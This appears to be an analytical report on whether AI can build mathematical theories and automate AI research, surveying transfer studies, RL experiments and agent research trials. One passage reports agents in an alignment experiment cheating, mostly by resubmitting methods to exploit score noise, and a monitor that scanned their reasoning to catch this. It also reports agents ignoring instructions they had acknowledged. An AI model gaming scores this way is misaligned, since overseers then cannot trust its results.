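Ramanujan's conjecture is that, for every prime p, the coefficient of q^p is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 2, the limit is about 90.5 and the coefficient is −24. Pierre Deligne, one of the letter's signatories, completed the proof in the 1970s using a large theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed to count solutions of equations.

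Sarnak's test has a right answer, and nobody can change the criterion for passing afterwards. To pass, a system would have to rebuild something like Grothendieck's theory or solve the problem without it. Solving it without the theory would be remarkable, but it would show that the problem didn't need the theory and leave open whether the system could build one. The test would also be hard to run on a language model, since the training data would have to exclude Deligne's proof and the theory behind it.

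Waiting for experts to recognise a new theory has its own problems, because early accuracy and beauty can both favour the wrong one. In the interview *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Patel says that Copernicus's model, with the planets moving in circles around the Sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. Judging by early accuracy would therefore have favoured Ptolemy. Tao adds that Johannes Kepler had a theory he found absolutely beautiful, in which cubes and other regular solids fitted between the planets' spheres. Judging by beauty might have favoured that theory, which was wrong.

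*From Solvers to Research* reports that Tao frames claims about AI by specifying the task, field, tools, cost, amount of human supervision and criterion for success. The claim that "AI cannot build theories" specifies none of these, and would be easier to test if it did. A testable version might be that, by the end of 2028, no definition a model came up with unprompted will have appeared in ten papers by outside mathematicians on problems the model was never given. The numbers are arbitrary, and the test would count fashionable definitions as well as deep ones and miss ideas that catch on slowly, as Grassmann's did.

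## Whether gains on well-defined problems carry over to other abilities

If training on well-defined problems also improves theory-building, the first step of the pessimistic argument about research automation is wrong. Nobody has measured this effect directly. Researchers have instead checked whether models that do well in mathematics also do well at other tasks, and how training a model on mathematics alone changes its other abilities.

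### What benchmark scores have in common

Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank in other subjects nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

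Principal component analysis summarises such patterns by putting all the benchmarks on a common scale and finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If every pair of n benchmarks had the same positive correlation r, the weights would be equal and this sum would account for a fraction r + (1 − r)/n of the total variation. For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7, that is 73%. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

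Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one weighted sum of benchmark scores, with all weights positive, accounts for about half the variation in models' scores. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the comparison explicit by treating 39 models as if they were people taking 14 tests.

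The next sum was barely larger than would be expected from random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which models act as agents, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The gap later seemed to narrow. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) put the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general scores.

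None of this can show that training on mathematics improved anything else. Suppose a company trains its models separately on mathematics and coding, and over three years their scores rise from 20 to 40 to 60 in mathematics and from 30 to 50 to 70 in coding. The scores would correlate perfectly even if neither kind of training affected the other score. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods have higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

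Epoch calls these possibilities the "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives all the scores, and the "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately. It sees Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. The narrowing gap doesn't show which world is real, because Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics. Even in the deep world, the underlying ability might not extend to theory-building, because the most heavily weighted benchmarks all consist of tasks with checkable results.

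### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, only on mathematics and compared their other abilities before and after. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

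The effect of training on mathematics on other abilities can depend on the training method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.6% to 57.7%. Imitation raised the science score almost as much, but lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

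A newer study found less transfer from reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems, using data from Huan and colleagues. The table shows some of the models' scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
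| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

After Gemma and the Qwen base model were trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on four of the six benchmarks outside mathematics. This may be partly because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning how to present an answer.

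On the planning benchmark, two studies found very different gains from training, mostly because they got different scores for the same untrained Qwen model. Huan and colleagues scored it at 10.7%, while Cheng and colleagues scored it at 54.3%. After training, the two groups' models scored almost the same, 65.4% and 66.1%, so the apparent gain was 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second.

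*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found little transfer out of mathematics. Training on mathematics barely improved models' performance in coding and science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

Transfer into mathematics seems easier. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on each of four subjects, and every version gained about 20 points on a standard mathematics benchmark. Scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model trained on those subjects. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic tasks raised performance by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its AIME 2024 score rose to 46.2%, compared with 33.1% without them.

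One explanation, from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), is that models are pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out abilities they already have in those areas. Pretraining includes fewer logic puzzles and tables, so models need direct training on those. If this is right, a rise in mathematics scores after training on games is weak evidence that the model has learned to reason better in general.

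OpenAI describes the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture as general-purpose. If that is accurate, a model doesn't have to specialise in mathematics to do research in it, and this model's other training may have helped. That would be transfer into mathematics, and it wouldn't show that mathematical training made the model better at anything else. Even the transfer into mathematics is uncertain, because a general-purpose model's training would also include a lot of mathematics.

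### Extending, combining and abandoning a method

For theory-building, the most relevant kind of transfer may be within mathematics, from applying a known method to finding a different one. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested this with problems that programs generated from 40 templates. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is now well out of date, on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested it on three kinds of new problem:

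- *Exploratory* problems need the same method on a harder case. A model that has learned to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
- *Compositional* problems need two methods that the model learned separately. After practising common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
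- *Transformative* problems look familiar but need a different approach.

In one transformative example, the training problem is to count the five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem is to count the n-letter words one can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases takes longer as n grows, but the disallowed words are easy to count. Of the 3ⁿ possible words, only the three that repeat a single letter n times are disallowed, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

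Training helped most with exploratory problems, though unevenly. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On compositional problems, the separate skills often improved a lot, one of them by nearly 70 points, but most combinations of skills improved by only a few points, if at all. The best combination gained 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one greatly reduced that gain.

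Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most cases. In one family, about the rank of a matrix, training on well-defined problems raised the model's accuracy by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on unconventional ones, which needed another approach.

The experiment's design made this outcome fairly likely. A familiar tactic could solve every training problem, so the model earned no reward for learning when to abandon it. Developers of leading models train them on far more varied problems, some of which reward unusual tactics. Larger models have since abandoned the usual approach on harder problems. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 without the opening step that people had taken for decades, although nobody outside OpenAI can say which part of its training made that possible.

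Cheng and colleagues tested their newer models on OMEGA. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's score from 11.4% to 17.7%, and adding coding problems raised it to 25.1%, while Gemma's score barely changed. They averaged scores across the three kinds of problem, so Qwen may not have improved on the transformative ones. Those problems need a clever trick that people already know. A high score on them would be evidence of flexibility, but someone can be flexible without ever inventing a concept that helps with other problems.

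### Does the training add anything new?

Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model has produced itself, so it might teach the model to reason in new ways, or just make it more likely to produce good solutions it could already reach. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

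Suppose an untrained model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and a harder one in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve the easier one and would have a 92% chance of solving the harder one, for an average of 96%. The trained model's average would be only 50%.

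Yue and colleagues found this pattern on all their mathematics benchmarks. On one of them, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current reinforcement learning had not produced new kinds of reasoning, but thought that longer training or better exploration might.

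The later evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen on mathematics lowered the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%, but raised the share on AIME 2025 from 77% to 83%. Each contest has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. On BoxNet, a non-mathematical task that the model rarely solved before this training, the share rose from 34% to 51%.

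Cheng and colleagues also sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by approach. Over 16 attempts at each question, the average number of different approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach found in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model may still have been able to use these approaches, since one that it used in 2% of its answers would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

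They explain the mixed results with a mathematical model in which training only changes how often a system chooses each strategy from a fixed list. For example, a system might use strategies A, B and C on a new problem 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and then train on problems that favour A and C equally. In the extreme case, it stops using B, and A and C rise in proportion to 86% and 14%. The system gets better at problems that only C can solve and can no longer solve those that need B. This shows that changing how often a system uses each strategy could be enough to produce both transfer and forgetting. The model can't show that training never adds a strategy, because they assume the list is fixed.

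Problems that a model never solves give reinforcement learning nothing to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, showed five models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of their ability, then went back to reinforcement learning, and did this three times. On average, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A few worked solutions can therefore substantially increase the range of problems a model can solve. But the new ideas came from the teacher, and a frontier model may have no teacher to supply a theory it lacks.

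The distinction between new reasoning and better choices also matters less for long arguments because, as with the 200-token definition earlier, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole argument is right. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems, training that only makes good steps more likely could still let a model complete long proofs that it would in practice never have completed before. It might do the same for a theory that takes many steps to develop, provided the training rewards the result.

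### Mathematics as training for research

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks mathematics will help with other research mainly because it requires long, consistent reasoning. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, he says that a mathematical problem can take days, weeks or years of thought, and that a single mistake can invalidate the whole argument. A model that solves such problems therefore has to notice and correct its own errors. He says OpenAI is "hoping" that this ability will generalise, just as people study mathematics partly to learn to think logically.

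His colleague Ernest Ryu expects models to keep mathematical notes the way Codex does when it works on a large program over many sessions, summarising what it has done and storing the rest in files. He predicts that this will let them solve problems that need more than 50 pages of thinking. OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes proof supports his prediction, but the technique came from coding, so this is again transfer into mathematics.

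The training experiments don't test Bubeck's idea very well, because they used fairly small models and mostly short tasks, while he is talking about work that lasts for days. They do give some reason for doubt, since training on mathematics made some models worse at using tools or following instructions, which research also requires. Long reasoning is also not always consistent. Sun and colleagues examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a leading model in early 2025, and found that in about 38% of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, it had first reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one. Models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has shown how much of that improvement came from training on mathematics.

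Bubeck also says that OpenAI's training techniques are very general, and he expects similar progress in all the sciences. This argument doesn't depend on transfer from mathematics, because if the same techniques work on biology problems, a company can train a model on biology directly. But the company would need suitable problems and a way to score the answers, and both are harder to find outside mathematics.

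In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski disputes the idea that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning will have mastered intelligence, a view he attributes to several AI start-ups. He argues that many important decisions have no provable answer. One of his examples is the Prussian legal code of 1794, which was meant to cover every possible situation. Its more than 17,000 articles left technical terms undefined, and judges still had to interpret the code when it gave no answer. He sees the same difficulty in scientific modelling, where a program can run correctly and give consistent predictions while relying on assumptions that nobody should accept.

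This is a good objection to treating mathematics as sufficient for intelligence, but a weaker argument against transfer. Practice at finding errors in proofs might make a model better at noticing a bad assumption, even if no one can prove which assumption is best. Kucharski's point also applies to mathematics, since no proof can settle which definition to choose.

Bubeck claims that models can now do some of this less well-defined work. He says OpenAI's models have become so good at asking questions that people consider writing papers about them. He also says this took some "research innovation", which suggests that the ability did not simply appear as the models got better at solving problems. If so, this is slight evidence for the contingent world, in which developers can improve both abilities but have to work on each.

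## How AI systems perform on AI research itself

Developers can test whether a model can do AI research by giving it AI research to do, so they don't have to infer this from its performance in mathematics. A program can score some of the tasks they have tried, but others are open questions whose answers only an expert can judge. The same model can do very well on the scored tasks and badly on the open questions.

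### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

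Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. The human figure also covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week. Still, both models started from the same code, and the improvement between them in under a year is very large.

Models have also become good at reproducing other people's results. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis to see whether it gets the same results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

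A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 left more of the work to the agents. They studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents reached 97%, using a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so some of the gain may have been specific to the test.

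### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving users or helping with a harmful request. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce each one in a small open model. Five agents worked on a failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours, and each repeated the same loop:

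1. Read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of everything the group has tried.
2. Propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects banned shortcuts such as training on benchmark data.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate program for scoring.
5. Post the score, then start a fresh session with only a file of notes.

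A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to help on every benchmark to get an overall score above zero. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0.

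The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the trial doesn't show that an agent could replace the full training.

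Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as direct. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points above the methods' true level. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four,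 the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

Runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction, with 30 runs in each group. This suggests that the starting point matters little when a group of agents can test 150 methods in two days. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because the agents in every run could read the same survey of human research.

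The agents also did not need to be very original. On sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of their methods used one basic approach from the published literature. Two extra runs accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. The resulting methods did at least as well as the usual one on the benchmarks, but in the wider audit one did much better and the other did worse. This kind of AI research seems to need little new theory, at least once someone has identified the failure and built a benchmark for it.

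### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that no program could grade. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. Those researchers had spent months on the question and could review the agent's work.

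One question was whether developers can break a model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was how to build a system that warns when new data makes a model less accurate, without access to the correct predictions. The models it monitors make predictions from tables, such as financial records. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, rented chips for experiments, and web access.

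The original authors clearly rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the warning system 1 out of 6. Twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept" beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising.

The framing of the questions doesn't seem to have been the problem. The authors wrote the questions themselves, without hinting at an approach, and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but most of the collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

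The agents went wrong mostly in how they judged evidence. They tested good hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that the kind of detector it had looked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

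Weak tests can ruin a project even if every hypothesis is sensible. Suppose a small experiment has a 30% chance of showing that a good idea works. An agent that gives up on an idea after one failed experiment will discard 70% of its good ideas. If it gave up only after three independent experiments had failed, it would discard 34%.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have run better tests. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, often for the same faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over.

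Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. We can't tell from the logs which explanation is right. Neither agent started again, so we don't know whether doing so would have led to a better idea.

The team repeated the warning-system project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, which the reviewers would probably have counted as an improvement. But it made many of the same mistakes, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, before it had properly tested one.

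Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team acknowledges that some of its members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Stronger models have come out since, and the team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in this kind of research.

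Even so, the contrast with the alignment experiment is striking, because Opus 4.8 did the work in both:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | people | people |
| What measured progress | benchmark scores | the agent's own judgement and AI reviews |
| Time to test an idea | about 30 minutes of training, plus scoring | up to the agent |
| Ideas tried | about 150 | at most six main approaches in the warning-system project |
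| Result | improvement on all ten failures | two rejections |

The leaderboard kept the best method, so the alignment agents didn't have to decide whether their results were good enough. Each agent started every round afresh and could see the other agents' results. In the open-ended projects, the agents had to select the best results themselves. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of agents, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having a score. Still, Opus 4.8 can clearly carry out the steps of a research project, and it did much better when it didn't have to judge which steps had worked.

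### Choosing the next step

*Research taste* is the ability to choose questions, experiments and concepts that prove fruitful. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. The company found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

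Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure comes from 129 moments and has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't mean that the models have better taste than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure also applies to Mythos Preview, at least 68% of the researchers' decisions would have to be as poor as those in the main set for the model to win more than half of all comparisons. Anthropic doesn't say how common such decisions are.

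The test also relies on Claude to judge Claude, and it covers only the next step in an investigation that a person has already chosen. Choosing which problem to investigate is harder to test, because the result may take months and nobody learns what a different choice would have produced. Anthropic itself says that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. The agents in the open-ended projects failed at the last two.

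A cleaner test would be to have a model predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. Chen and colleagues propose training such a forecaster so that researchers can reserve expensive experiments for the most promising ideas. Its predictions would be right or wrong, so developers could train it with verifiable rewards. This would turn part of research taste into a well-defined problem, though only for experiments that someone had already thought of.

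### What the companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based its claim on its own measurements. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would also be able to set its own research questions.

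The intern needs a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at a hypothetical 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. An intervention could be anything from rescuing a failing agent to adding a detail the researcher had forgotten, so the intervention rate doesn't show what the agents lacked.

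The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data in an essay from the same month, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's conclusion as saying that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. That fits the frequent interventions. But OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths, so AI may soon be able to automate longer chunks.

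OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI classification that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share could be small even if agents can plan research, because a decision about what to study may take a paragraph while the code to study it takes thousands of lines. Researchers may also prefer to make such decisions themselves.

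Anthropic uses a scale, also from Epoch AI, that goes from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, where a system would also have to identify the problem.

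The 26% therefore measures how much people delegate, and a model could score well on it without being able to choose a research question. It also depends on which tasks people decide to do. If a company with 100 tasks, none of them led by AI, adds 35 new ones that AI leads, the share rises from 0% to 26% although people still do all their old work. Something like this happens at Anthropic, where Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce a type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

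Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks from Anthropic's staff in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions. In Anthropic's example, a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the one setting responsible. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but anyone could confirm the answer by changing the setting and seeing whether the crashes stopped. "Open-ended" here means that the method was left open, whereas in the two NeurIPS projects it was also unclear what would count as success.

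Estimates of the overall effect on research are less certain. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its questions and their framing.

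METR then examined Anthropic's research from the inside. In its report of 5 November, which Globaia summarises, METR estimated that the pace of AI progress there had about doubled. This was higher than the figure in Anthropic's latest system card, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. According to Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Much of the data is private, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

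If METR is roughly right, AI can speed up AI research a great deal while people still choose the directions. But the estimate measures progress with an index of benchmark scores, so it is better evidence of how fast models are improving at tasks with checkable answers than of whether they are getting closer to choosing good questions.

### Is it the same gap as in mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics models do best, where great persistence finds many easy gains that people have missed. Noahpinion quotes him to support the expectation of faster progress. The alignment agents are a good example, since they succeeded by trying many variations on published methods.

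The failures in mathematics and AI research are less alike. In mathematics, sceptics doubt that models can invent concepts. The agents in the two open-ended projects had more ordinary weaknesses, such as testing ideas on too little data and claiming more than the results supported. The personality paper got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality, although Nguyen found no original positive contribution in the other paper. An experimenter has to decide how much evidence is enough, and practice at proofs may not teach that, because a proof either works or it doesn't.

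The length of the tasks explains some of the trouble. As the projects went on, the agents ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start, including the page limit, and one never used a paid review it had available. OpenAI also found that agents needed more steering on more complex tasks. But both agents made their worst decisions in the first fourteen hours of the six days, when they gave up on their best ideas. Being able to work for longer would not have helped much unless they had also kept those ideas.

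Slow feedback probably matters more. Suppose one of 20 ideas works and an agent tests them in random order. It will need 10.5 tests on average, which takes about five hours if each test takes 30 minutes and three weeks if each takes two days. Good taste in choosing which ideas to test first can therefore save weeks when tests are slow, but only hours when they are fast. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on alignment failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their finding that human direction made no difference might not hold for those failures.

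Unreliable self-checking is the explanation that best fits the evidence from the open-ended projects. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the experts considered fatal, but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. An agent can't learn which of two directions is better from a reviewer that rejects everything, just as a model learns nothing in reinforcement learning from a batch of attempts that all fail. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers, but they had only two papers to test theirs on, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

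Even a numerical score doesn't remove the problem. In the alignment experiment, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might give it a higher score. A monitoring program flagged suspicious cases by scanning the full record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 then reviewed each one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is harder to supervise, so its results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

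Unreliable checking could also be what the two gaps have in common. A language model was barely better than chance at picking out the main definitions in Mathlib, and the agents' reviewers were poor guides to which experiments were worth pursuing. One could test this by repeating the NeurIPS projects with an expert who tells the agent at the end of each day whether to continue in its current direction. If the agent then produced a good paper, its main weakness would have been judging its own work. If it abandoned its bad ideas but had nothing better, the problem would look much more like the one in mathematics.

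## How much a missing ability would slow automated research

If AI systems became excellent at running experiments but stayed bad at inventing concepts, people would have to keep supplying the concepts. How much this slowed research would depend on how much research time goes into inventing concepts and whether researchers could find ways around the missing ability.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

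Take a project that used to need 100 days, and suppose AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 50 times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 21.6 days and runs about 4.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of research time by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

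| Share of time that AI speeds up (f) | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

The value of 50 for s comes from Dwarkesh Patel. Noahpinion quotes him as expecting an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because models work about ten times as fast and can run day and night. At that speed, making AI faster hardly helps. When f is 0.8, doubling s to 100 raises the speed-up only from 4.6 to 4.8, but keeping s at 50 and raising f to 0.9 increases it to 8.5.

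Estimates of f are rough. In an older study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to pass certain coding and debugging tests might automate half their hours. That would make research at most twice as fast. One participant warned that the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

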